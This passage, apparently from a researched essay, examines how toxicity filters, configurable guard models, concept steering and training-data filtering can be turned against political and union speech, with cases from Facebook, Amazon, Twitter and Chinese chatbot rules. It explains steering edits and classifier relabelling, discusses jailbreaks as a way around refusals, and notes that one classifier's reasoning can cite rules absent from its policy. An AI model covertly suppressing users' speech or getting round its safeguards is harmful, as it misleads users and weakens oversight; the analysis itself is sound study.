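| No filter | 100% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

Only about 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or higher, so even the mildest filter mostly discarded text that Perspective rated as probably harmless. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 35% of the dataset and improved the result by three percentage points.

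The strictest filter also made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions got worse for all the groups tested, but more so for text about actresses than about actors, and for tweets in African American English than in white-aligned English. People found the filtered models less toxic, but after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic were false positives. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

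Welbl and colleagues didn't measure the effect on political text, and they prove that the usual measure of a model's quality can miss such effects. This measure, the loss, is higher when the model predicts text less well. Suppose a filter checks the model's output and lets through at least a share ε of any kind of text. For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words), the filter can raise the loss per token by at most:

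−(ln ε) / n

If a filter blocked 99 of every 100 political texts the model wrote, ε would be 0.01. For 500-token texts, the loss would rise by at most 4.6/500, or about 0.009, from a normal level of about 2.4. A developer who watched only the loss could miss that political writing had nearly disappeared from the model's output.

Other filters may remove more political writing than toxicity classifiers do. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many mentions of named people seven filters removed from web text. Perspective removed about 0.1%, and a list of sexual words removed between 1.6% and 4.2%, depending on the person's gender and origin. Two "quality" filters, which keep text resembling Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit, removed between 11% and 45%. The study didn't cover politics, but quality filters could also remove angry posts about ministers, because such posts don't read much like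 Wikipedia. A developer who checks only the toxicity filter for lost political speech may therefore miss larger losses from other filters.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* provides some evidence for keeping toxic text. Its 4chan experiment kept the amount of clean text constant and added between 0% and 25% toxic text. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on ToxiGen, a test about demographic groups, before and after the researchers steered the models away from toxicity.

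| Training data | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 28.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

Strong steering damaged the 4chan-trained model's general predictions more than the clean model's. But even when the damage was about equal, the 4chan-trained model was less toxic (8.2 against 19.8). Toxicity after steering rose again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* also reports a smaller benefit from training on human-style preferences, which lowered the clean model's toxicity score to 38.9 and the 4chan-trained model's to 27.5.

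This is good evidence against assuming that cleaner data is always better, but the models had only about a billion parameters and the researchers scored the results with Perspective. Anyone who can run the model without steering gets the more toxic version. The posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, so the researchers added a lot of political argument along with the abuse, but they didn't test whether the model became better at discussing politics.

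Other evidence supports filtering. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from the training data of very small models. Social bias fell significantly and performance dropped slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so removing toxic sentences in particular seems to have helped reduce bias. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering gives lasting protection against dangerous biological knowledge, and raises the question of why it doesn't seem to do the same for toxicity. A plausible reason is that a model can pick up rudeness from a few examples but can't easily work out a missing laboratory method.

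Developers can also rewrite toxic passages instead of deleting them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that this made models much less toxic with almost no effect on their other abilities. In the BabyLM experiment, however, rewriting barely reduced bias. Rewriting political text also has the same weakness as rewriting the tweets. If "the transport minister is a lying parasite" becomes "I disagree with the transport minister", the accusation of lying is lost.

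### Weighing the losses against abuse

Habibi and colleagues cite research showing that toxic language itself discourages people from joining discussions and silences minorities in particular, which was Jigsaw's original concern. So a filter that removes some harmless messages might still leave more people willing to speak.

At the lower threshold, the invented filter blocks 16,000 toxic messages and wrongly flags 12,650 harmless ones. If each toxic message would have deterred people from writing at least 0.8 harmless messages, the filter increases the number of harmless messages posted. Compared with the higher threshold, the lower one catches 4,000 more toxic messages but wrongly flags 6,325 more harmless ones, so each extra toxic message would have to deter about 1.6 harmless ones to justify the change. The classifier was also less sure about these extra messages, so many of them are probably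 milder. A moderate filter can therefore be worth having even when a stricter one isn't.

Nobody seems to have measured how many messages an abusive message deters. Knowing the number wouldn't settle where to set the threshold, because the filter and the abuse silence different people. A bus driver whose harmless post about a minister is removed gains nothing when the filter makes someone else feel safe enough to discuss football.

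Accepting many false positives is easier to justify on a forum than in training data. An abusive forum message reaches its target at once, whereas one in training data reaches nobody unless the model produces something similar, and the developer can still intervene before that happens. In experiments by Welbl and colleagues, filtering the output of a model trained on unfiltered data cut the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 44% to 5%. The strictest training-data filter only reduced it to 17%, after discarding 78% of the documents.

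## How a classifier or concept label is turned to another purpose

The filters in those experiments removed harmless text by accident. Someone who wants to remove political speech can use the same tools, often by changing only the labels or the instructions.

During training, the software measures how far a classifier's score for each text, p, is from the label y, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless:

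loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The software then adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss. If the classifier gives the post about the lying minister a score of 0.2, a label of 0 produces a loss of 0.22 and a small adjustment, while a label of 1 produces a loss of 1.61 and an adjustment that raises the score. The formula doesn't refer to slurs, bombs or ministers, so anyone who can change the labels can use software written for hate speech to train a classifier for political speech.

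Ball and Hackemann compare alignment methods, the techniques for making models behave as intended, to nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and bombs. They recognise that every such method suppresses or alters something, so they define misuse narrowly. It must violate human rights such as freedom of expression, or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. By that standard, a bank might be misusing these methods if it secretly had its chatbot play down complaints about its fees, but not if it openly limited the chatbot to banking.

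The table compares four ways of repurposing a system. Ball and Hackemann rate run-time controls, retraining and data filtering for access, cost and depth. Their ratings don't cover visibility or the weakening of concepts, so those entries are rougher estimates. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Change | Access needed | Computing cost | Depth | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
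| Rewrite the policy | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Superficial | Users may see a block, but rarely the policy |
| Retrain on new labels | The weights | Moderate to high | Persistent | Users may see more refusals, but not the labels |
| Weaken a concept | The weights and the running system | Low once someone has located the concept | Lasts while the edit is active | Users have only the answers to go on |
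| Filter training data | The training pipeline | Very high | Fundamental | Gaps look like ordinary ignorance |

Filtering training data is very expensive for someone who has to train a new model just to apply the filter, but it adds little to the cost for a developer that is about to train one anyway. Access is a more important limit than cost. A company that rents a chatbot can change the chatbot's instructions but not its training data. A government usually has no direct access to either, but it can order a company that does to make the change.

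### Rewriting the written policy

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that lets users set the unsafe categories and the threshold for each request, without retraining. In one of its examples, a creative-writing site switches off political filtering, but an employer could use the same setting to switch it on.

As the Bluesky tests showed, however, guard models don't always follow the policy they receive. In the online discussion *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, celmore25 described giving an older Meta guard model two new categories. One barred political topics, and the other barred talk of financial firms that compete with JP Morgan. When a customer in the test conversation asked about savings rates at Goldman Sachs, the model labeled the message safe.

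Someone from Meta's Llama team replied that the model's unsafe score for the original prompt was 0.020. Rewording the competitors category to forbid any mention of rivals, with Goldman Sachs as an example, raised the score to 0.148. Adding a note that Goldman Sachs competes with JP Morgan raised it to 0.202. All three scores would fall below a threshold of 0.5. The politics category was not really tested, because nobody in the conversation mentioned politics and nobody reworded that category. This is one anecdote about a banking rule, but it shows that a short ban on a subject may have little effect on a model trained on ordinary harms. The Llama team member acknowledged that the model might not generalise well to unusual categories, and suggested training it further on examples.

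OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two downloadable classifiers that read a policy alongside each text and reason about whether the text breaks it. Older classifiers infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules means retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, developers can "apply any policy", including one they wrote themselves, without retraining. OpenAI suggests uses unrelated to safety, such as finding gaming forum posts that discuss cheating. The licence lets anyone use and modify the models, and people can run them on their own machines, where OpenAI can't see which policies they write.

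OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies at once. The larger model got every label right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a much bigger general-purpose model. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. A classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵).

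OpenAI's models had F1 scores of about 0.83 and 0.80 on two public test sets. Both sets cover fairly ordinary moderation, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would apply a rule against criticising ministers. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform them, and that the models are slow and costly to run on all of a platform's content.

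A good way to check whether a classifier uses its policy is to keep the content the same and change the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs one image with two policies that require opposite answers, and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that applies its own fixed definition of harm will fail. One existing guard model scored 62.5 on policy families that also appear in the benchmark's training data, but only 39.5 on new definitions. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test a guard model under a single policy, even when they advertise it as configurable, so they can easily miss this weakness.

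Newer text classifiers look more capable. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents guard models that judge the behaviour of AI agents using policies whose rule names have no fixed meaning. "Rule 3" could forbid threats in one company's policy and talk of pay in another's. The version with 4 billion parameters was right 89.3% of the time on one test of user-written policies and 71.8% on another. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 cases, taking 58 milliseconds on average, or 240 if the model must first find the right policy in a large collection. At that speed, cost would be unlikely to stop anyone from checking every message.

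Repurposing a classifier can be harmless. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gave the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model a policy for catching leaks of confidential data through AI coding tools. It also tested the same policy file on models from Meta, Mistral and Anthropic to see how well it carried over. Someone with a policy against discussing labor strikes could likewise try it on several suppliers' models, so one supplier's refusal might not matter much.

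Ball and Hackemann worry that companies will apply the strictest government's rules to everyone, because training a separate model for each region costs too much. A company that can cheaply set the policy for each request has less reason to apply those rules everywhere. This helps users in other countries, but not people who live under the strict government.

A policy is also easy for an outsider to read, if the company shares it. gpt-oss-safeguard also writes out its reasoning, so an auditor with access to the logs might read there that it flagged a post for insulting a minister. But OpenAI cautions that this reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy.

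### Retraining on new labels

When a description isn't enough, a developer can relabel examples and retrain the classifier on them. VirbiusGuard's developer did this with a small free model, which learned to block even neutral mentions of politics. Ball and Hackemann note that a chatbot's developer can recruit sympathetic labellers and brief them carefully, so that the model learns to prefer one political position.

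They describe the effects as persistent but shallower than those of data filtering, since further training or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) can undo them. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) provides some support for this. Tam compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and match human preferences. When given "Medicare for All would" to complete, the earlier version continued with "be a disaster for the American people", while the later one described the proposal neutrally.

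Tam also measured where 84 prompts fell along a line inside the model that separates Republican from Democratic language. The prompts' positions spanned a range of 1.75 in the earlier version and 0.40 in the later one. The line still existed after training, and pushing the model along it could bring partisan answers back. Tam acknowledges that the earlier version's scores may not measure partisanship properly, because she found the line in the later version.

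If the finding holds for other subjects, it applies to censorship as well as neutrality. A model trained not to discuss strikes may still contain most of what it learned about them. Someone with the weights could probably recover that knowledge, but someone who can only chat with the model would find it harder.

### Weakening a concept

Concept steering changes a model's answers while leaving its weights alone. Developers usually have to search a finished model for the idea they want to change. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, which has the ideas built in. It has a concept bottleneck, a layer that breaks the model's internal state into concepts before the model chooses its words. The internal state is a long list of numbers, h, and the bottleneck rewrites it as a sum:

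h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from 33,732 named concepts, u comes from about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned, and ε is the remainder. Each possible word's score is a linear function of h, so the software can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to it.

Suppose a model like this is completing "The drivers should", and the only candidates for the next word are "strike", with a score of 3, and "wait", with a score of 2. A concept named "trade unions" supplies 2 of the 3 points for "strike" and none for "wait". The probability of "strike" is e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. If somebody removes the concept's contribution, the score for "strike" drops to 1 and its probability to 27%. The model still writes a fluent sentence, and the user sees no refusal.

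To strengthen a concept, Guide Labs adds its direction to the internal state. To weaken it, the developer subtracts the direction and also lowers the score of each word that the concept favours:

new score = old score − s × max(0, a)

Here, s is the strength of the edit and a is how much the concept favours the word. Without the "max", the edit would raise the score of every word the concept disfavours. For a concept about publishing, plain subtraction lowered the scores of "ISBN" and "Penguin" but raised those of "problem" and "breakpoints".

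Guide Labs built the list of concepts mostly by machine. A language model tagged passages from 6.6 million documents, software grouped the tags, and the language model named the groups. The company then sorted the concepts by the Library of Congress's classification for books, whose classes include Political Science and Law, so the list includes political concepts. About 15% of the list, or some 5,000 concepts, falls under Social Sciences, which covers economics, sociology and business. The list very likely has something on trade unions, though the class names alone don't prove it. A further 38 labels cover references to demographic groups.

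Guide Labs tested strengthening on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and for how well the text read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompt that describes the concept | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
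| Steering, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did but made the writing worse, and overall the two methods did about equally well. Before the extra training, steering at any strength failed to bring out roughly a third of concepts, a problem Guide Labs associates with the less common ones. Someone who wants a chatbot to promote an idea may therefore gain little by steering it instead of giving it a hidden instruction.

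A censor would be more interested in weakening concepts, for which there is less evidence. Guide Labs illustrates it with the publishing concept, and a random sample of 72 concepts from nearly 34,000 is a poor guide to politics or labour in particular. Weakening "trade unions" might not remove the idea anyway, because related concepts such as wages or industrial disputes could carry some of it, as could the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

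Steering also works on models without a bottleneck. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it". They put an instruction before half of them, for example to answer as someone who is afraid of marriage, and looked for the internal direction that separated the two halves. Adding that direction strengthens the idea, and subtracting it weakens it. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards about 95% of 512 concepts, while earlier methods managed fewer than half. The concepts were fears, places, personas, kinds of expert and moods, so the test didn't cover political positions.

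In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the same Llama model and trained a simple classifier on its internal states to tell the parties apart. Given the model's state at one layer for one tweet from each party, the classifier scored the Republican tweet higher about 94% of the time. Tam later used the line along which the classifier separated the parties to compare the two versions of the model.

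She then changed the internal state as the model completed 150 political prompts. To remove the partisan part, she subtracted it:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Here w is a vector of length 1 along the line, and h · w measures how far the state h lies along it. Tam could also push the state further towards either party. On a $15 minimum wage, pushing left produced a completion citing a think-tank study about higher earnings for 41 million workers, while pushing right produced one about a $1,200 annual cost for the average family. She also found quotations attributed to real politicians that she couldn't trace to anything they had said.

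The control was imprecise. When pushed to the right on repealing Obamacare, the model still produced an argument against repeal. Removing the partisan part made a sentence about Bernie Sanders neutral but left a conservative argument against Medicare for All. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild it. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports shifting models' political leanings in several languages without full retraining, by editing some of their attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another. These experiments are good evidence that someone can change a model's political slant by altering its internal workings. They didn't test making a model avoid a subject altogether, which is a different task.

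Named concepts make tampering easier to investigate. In the Llama model, an edit like Tam's is an unlabeled list of 4,096 numbers. In Steerling, an edit that uses the named list has to specify a particular concept, so an auditor could list the altered concepts and compare their contributions with those in a clean copy. But the auditor would need access to the running system, because steering doesn't change the model's weights and comparing them wouldn't reveal the edit.

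Concept names are also only a rough guide to what the concepts represent. In a small study by Guide Labs, people looked at the words most associated with each of 100 concepts, and in 17% of their responses they rated the words as not forming a recognisable idea. An auditor should check these words as well as the concept's name.

### Filtering the training data

Someone could also use the same concept labels to filter another model's training data. Guide Labs tagged about 11 billion passages by concept to train Steerling, and a developer could use those tags to drop every passage about a chosen subject without first building a classifier. This would also remove a lot of other text, because the tags are imprecise. When a language model rated how relevant the tags were to passages the tagger hadn't trained on, the average was 2.9 out of 5, where 2 means little more than a passing mention.

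Ball and Hackemann distinguish keyword filtering from filtering with a classifier. Keywords are enough to remove a named event or person, but removing a viewpoint takes a classifier, because people can express it in many different words. Better language models are making such classifiers easier to build. A keyword list containing "strike" and "picket" would catch most news about a bus strike, as well as many articles about baseball, but it would miss a post urging drivers to stay at home until the minister resigns.

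Filtering is the hardest change to reverse, since the developer has to restore the text and train the model again. It can also affect models outside the censor's control, because a government that removes criticism from the public web also removes it from foreign developers' training data. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, and they attribute this to censored web text in the training data.

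### Behrensen's dilemma

If the same tools serve both purposes, improving them may help censors. The philosopher Behrensen (2023) argues this in *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*. Large platforms need automated moderation, but the systems are biased and miss context. They flag slurs that a minority has reclaimed and overlook coded insults, such as the German far right's use of "Goldstück" (golden nugget) for refugees.

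Fixing this takes detailed knowledge of particular groups' speech and politics. In Kenya, for example, party allegiance is so closely tied to ethnicity that labellers struggle to separate political attacks from ethnic ones. Behrensen asks what would happen if developers did build a precise system with well-informed labellers. A system that understands coded racism could also be used against dissidents in China, Iran or Russia, who rely on coded language to avoid censorship. Governments already describe criticism as support for terrorism or defamation of the army, and they could easily call it hate speech too. This risk is a good reason to leave the technology flawed, although there are also good reasons to improve it.

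An invented example shows why accuracy matters to a censor. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts contain dissidents' coded language, and officials read every post that the classifier flags. A poor classifier catches 30% of the coded posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so the officials must read 50,250 posts to find 300 coded ones. With a better classifier that catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.5%, they find three times as many coded posts (900) while reading about an eighth as many posts overall (5,895).

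The argument is weaker if the government doesn't mind blocking innocent posts. Such a government can ban a whole list of words or close a forum, so a poor classifier protects nobody. Leaving the technology flawed also does harm, much of it to minorities whose ordinary speech the systems wrongly remove.

A detector for German far-right slang also won't recognize the slang of Iranian protesters. The censor still needs people who know the protesters' code, and has to put their knowledge into labels or a written policy. Llama Guard 2 gave a higher score only after someone spelled out that Goldman Sachs was a competitor. Models like gpt-oss-safeguard, which appeared after Behrensen wrote, make this step much easier, since a few paragraphs explaining the slang might be enough. The dilemma also depends on which flaw a developer fixes. It is strongest when the developer teaches a classifier to decode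 hidden meanings in general, because that helps a censor a lot, whereas teaching it not to flag African American Vernacular English helps very little.

### Replies to the warning

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that censors have other means. A government can ban a foreign model, as China has done, so stopping work on alignment wouldn't stop censorship. But a ban is obvious and deprives the country of a useful tool. An altered model lets the government keep the tool, and many users may never learn that anything is missing.

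Courts and legislation can limit abuse, at least in democracies, but Ball and Hackemann argue that this protection depends on a strong rule of law and on officials who can check what a model does, including a foreign one. The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act restrict some kinds of manipulation and require companies to report on their systems. In the United States, the constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model. It might also protect a company that chose to slant its model, because the First Amendment limits the government and can protect private speech. Courts are therefore a better defence against governments than against companies. Someone also has to bring a case, which is difficult when the change is a missing passage in the training data or a weakened concept.

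Ball and Hackemann oppose stopping this work because stopping would also harm people. They cite reported suicides that they link to missing or faulty safeguards in chatbots, and the help that an unrestricted model could give to terrorists. They also expect the danger to grow as models act with less supervision. Some people might still want the work to stop, on the libertarian view that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and because nobody expects Microsoft to check what people type in Word. The comparison with Word is limited, because Word doesn't supply instructions for a bomb.

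These are good reasons to keep working on safeguards against suicide and bomb-making, but weaker reasons to release general tools that can enforce any rule. A developer could build the safeguards without releasing such tools, but several are already free to download, so withholding another would probably achieve little unless it was much better than those.

Jailbreaks are sometimes defended as a safeguard against this kind of misuse. Ball and Hackemann describe the argument that researchers shouldn't eliminate them because they work like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship. A jailbreak may well get past a trained refusal, but it can't recover a passage that the developer removed before training. A user also has to suspect that an answer leaves something out before trying one, and the same jailbreak may unlock help with weapons.

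## Employers and governments that restrict union talk or political criticism

Most of the evidence so far shows that someone could turn a safety tool against political or union speech. Documented attempts are rarer, and some never got past a slide or a planning document. The type of tool also matters, because a list that blocks the word "union" shows what its author wanted to suppress but not how a toxicity classifier treats union talk.

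| Case | How far it went | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Workplace, 2020 | Proposed, then withdrawn | Block on automatically generated topics; method unknown |
| Twitter's "union buster" prompt, 2021 | Accidental, in a live test | Unknown |
| Amazon's staff app, 2022 | Proposed | Word list |
| Software that scores staff messages | Deployed, mainly against misconduct | Classifiers |
| China's chatbot rules, since 2023 | Deployed | Word lists, classifiers and trained refusals |
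| US order on "woke AI", 2025 | In force for federal purchasing | Contract terms, no filter |
| Grok's instructions, 2025 | Deployed, with some accidental effects | Written instructions to a language model |

### Union talk on company software

In June 2020, Facebook staff gave an internal demonstration of new features for Workplace, its chat and collaboration product for employers. Workplace listed trending topics from employees' posts, and one new feature would let an administrator remove topics from the list and block them. The American news site The Intercept reported that staff used "unionize" as the example. Workplace's customers included Walmart and Starbucks.

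Facebook employees protested, and the company took the presentation down the next day. A product manager apologised for the example, saying that the feature wasn't meant for censorship and that Workplace aimed to give everyone a voice "while maintaining a respectful work environment". A spokesperson said the feature was in early development and that Facebook had dropped its plans to release it while deciding what to do next.

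The product manager blamed a lack of context rather than bad intent. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, disagreed, arguing that Facebook wanted to make money from its customers' hostility to unions and thought this so normal that it put the example in a presentation. The evidence doesn't settle what the presenters intended. It also doesn't show that the feature would have deleted posts, since removing a subject from a trending list only makes it harder to find. In effect, the feature would have let employers act on a topic label without anyone having to call the topic harmful.

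The Intercept's *Leaked* (2022) describes internal Amazon documents about a planned app on which workers would praise each other in posts called "Shout-Outs" and earn virtual stars and badges. Executives hoped the app would make staff happier and less likely to leave, but they also worried about "the dark side of social media". They therefore planned an "auto bad word monitor" that would stop employees from sending posts containing a listed word. Managers could also suppress posts themselves.

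Besides slurs and swear words, the published list has 42 entries. Some are mild insults, such as "stupid". Others are common in workplace disputes, including "union", "grievance", "petition", "living wage", "pay raise" and "unfair". The list also includes "restrooms", presumably because of reports that Amazon workers had urinated in bottles to meet their quotas. According to a planning document, the company wanted to "lean towards being restrictive" to spare workers a negative experience.

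Amazon replied that it hadn't approved the programme and might never launch it. It also denied planning to screen many of the words, and said it might screen only offensive or harassing ones. The Intercept changed its headline to make clear that the app was still being planned. The leaked list is therefore good evidence of what somebody at Amazon drafted, but not of what the company did to its workers.

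The list would also have worked badly. "Thanks to Maria for a first-rate shift" might be blocked because "rate" is on the list, depending on how the software splits words, and praise for someone on the safety committee would certainly be blocked. "Let's all sign cards on Friday", which in an American warehouse could well refer to union cards, would get through because it contains no listed word. A classifier trained on examples of organising might catch that message, but the documents contain no sign that Amazon planned to build one.

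In early 2021, Twitter was testing software that was meant to detect abuse in replies and prompt people to reconsider before posting. A user tried to write "She's a union buster, Keith" about Neera Tanden, President Biden's nominee for budget director, whose think tank had laid off the unionised staff of its news site in 2019. The software warned that the reply might contain "potentially harmful or offensive language". Twitter told VICE that this was a mistake in an early test and that users could report such errors.

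The prompt didn't stop the user from posting, so the harm was small. But "union buster" is a criticism of an employer, and people arguing about labour disputes can hardly avoid such terms. Twitter didn't disclose which words triggered the prompt, or whether a word list or a classifier flagged them. One error isn't enough to tell whether the system flagged labour disputes more often than other arguments.

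### Software that scores staff messages

Employers can now buy classifiers to monitor workers' messages. Aware, which the security firm Mimecast bought in 2024, sells software that scores messages on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams for sentiment and toxicity. CNBC reported in February 2024 that Aware's customers included Walmart, Starbucks, Delta and Chevron. Microsoft's Purview Communication Compliance flags possible harassment, threats and discrimination for human reviewers.

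Employers have good reasons to want this software. Harassment harms workers, American law can hold a company liable for tolerating it, and victims often don't report it. Vendors have also added some protections. Microsoft's product hides employees' names from reviewers by default, and Aware told CNBC that its analytics tool reports on groups, although a separate tool can identify individuals. None of this is evidence that any customer has used the software against a union.

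The risk is that reviewers learn about more than the toxic language they are checking. Suppose a bus driver writes to colleagues, "The managers are parasites, and nobody should cover Sunday shifts until they fix the rota." A toxicity classifier might flag the insult, and the reviewer would then read about a planned refusal to work, even if the classifier has no category for unions. Group scores could have a similar effect. If toxicity rises sharply at one depot, head office learns where staff are angriest, which would help anyone trying to prevent a union drive.

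An employer can reduce this risk and still police harassment. It can limit the written policy to threats, slurs and abuse of named colleagues, and keep the reviewers separate from the managers who deal with unions. It can also delete its copies of flagged messages that turn out to be about working conditions. A general score for "toxicity" or "negative sentiment" is much harder to defend, because complaints about pay are usually negative.

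### What American labour law protects

Since the First Amendment doesn't bind private employers, the more useful law for workers is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It protects most private-sector employees when they organise a union, bargain collectively or act together for their "mutual aid or protection". Two warehouse workers who jointly complain about pay can be covered even without a union. The Act excludes supervisors, independent contractors, farm workers and government employees, among others.

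An employer breaks the law if it interferes with these rights, for example by spying on union activity or singling out union messages for a ban. A study that The Intercept cites found that employees filed about 100 charges under the Act between June 2009 and April 2011 over discipline or dismissal for online posts, most of them on Facebook.

In a published letter to Amazon about the planned app, the Office of Senator Warren (2022) cited the Act and told the company to improve conditions "rather than attempting to silence its workers". A senator's letter isn't a ruling, and Amazon would have had a defence, because a company can open an app for a narrow purpose, such as thanking colleagues, without allowing every other use. But a filter that blocks the words "union" and "grievance" looks like discrimination against protected talk, especially if staff may chat about football on the same app.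 A filter for slurs alone would be much easier to defend, and one for "rude" language would fall somewhere in between.

The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, decided in 2019 that employers could generally reserve their email and other systems for business, provided that they didn't discriminate against union messages and that workers had some other reasonable way to communicate. In 2023 the Board adopted a stricter test for workplace rules, under which it presumes a rule is unlawful if a worker could reasonably read it as discouraging protected activity. The employer must then show that a narrower rule wouldn't serve its purpose. Amazon's list would have had difficulty passing this test, because the company could have blocked slurs without also blocking "living wage".

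Board majorities often overturn each other's tests after a change of president, so an employer should check that both decisions still apply before relying on them. Enforcement has been less stable than the Act itself. President Trump dismissed a Board member in January 2025, which left the Board with too few members to decide cases for most of that year. The Senate confirmed two new members in December. In February 2025, the Board's acting general counsel withdrew a 2022 memo that had urged limits on intrusive electronic monitoring.

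A worker normally has six months to file a charge, but must first know that something happened. Workers will notice if an app rejects a message, but they may never learn of a score that only a manager sees. The Board can order a company to reinstate a dismissed worker with back pay or to drop an unlawful rule, but it can't impose a fine for the violation.

### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot

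China has gone much further than any of these employers. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". One clause prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. A developer that builds one filter for the whole clause will therefore list political criticism and pornography together as harms.

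The measures also require developers to write clear, compliant labelling rules, train their labellers, and explain the rules to inspectors on request. If a company discovers illegal output, it must stop or remove it, correct the model, for example by retraining it, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who use the service for illegal activities and report them. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, with criminal prosecution for the worst cases.

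"Harming the nation's image" is too vague for a programmer to test. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a later national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is more specific and lists 31 risks. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The first eight risks are violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power. The next nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest concern commercial violations, other people's rights and unreliable answers.

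The standard is formally a recommendation, but its stated purposes include supporting the registration of services that can shape public opinion. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some of the companies that have to follow the rules helped write them.

The standard's minimum numbers of test and refusal questions are far below the figures journalists reported in 2024. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on accounts from people familiar with the process, about what China's internet regulator demanded before approving a model. The keyword figure comes from the Financial Times, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

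| Material the developer prepares | Reported in 2024 | Minimum in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for safe answers | 20,000 to 70,000 | 2,000 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 5,000 to 10,000 | 500 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | No figure | 500 |
| Sensitive keywords | "Thousands" | 10,000 |

The lower numbers of questions don't necessarily mean that China has relaxed its demands. The regulator may ask for more than the published minimum when it reviews a model, and the larger figures may reflect how many questions companies prepared to be sure of passing. The larger figures are evidence of official practice in 2024 but don't show what the law requires today.

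About half of the refusal questions in the Journal's report were political, but the standard doesn't require that many. It sets a minimum of 20 refusal questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, or 340 of the 500. Only three of those risks are plainly about politics: subversion, national security and image, and separatism or social stability. A company could meet the minimum with 60 political questions, or 12% of the set. It can choose the subjects of the other 160, and a nervous company might make most of them political.

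Some of the questions make the tests' political purpose clear. A reader's comment under the first Language Log post lists several that the Financial Times attributed to Fudan University in Shanghai. One asks how to express support for Hong Kong's autonomy and civil liberties through a political seminar. Most developers elsewhere would treat this peaceful request as ordinary political discussion.

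### Refusing and not refusing

A Chinese chatbot can't pass the standard's tests by refusing every question. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal sets, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs".

A chatbot that avoids politics will therefore fail. A developer has to teach it to discuss the political system without producing anything on the list of risks, and the easiest way is probably to have it repeat the official account. The rule against excessive refusal, which would protect users in most countries, may also encourage propaganda here. However, companies write their own question sets, so they can fill the second set with easy questions about dynasties and national parks as long as they cover the required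 subjects.

The standard also bars developers from training on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. If 600 of an online forum's 10,000 posts (6%) contain banned content, for example, the developer loses the other 9,400 as well. The state has also offered material to replace what developers remove. Ball and Hackemann describe a "mainstream values corpus" that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, developed for training models.

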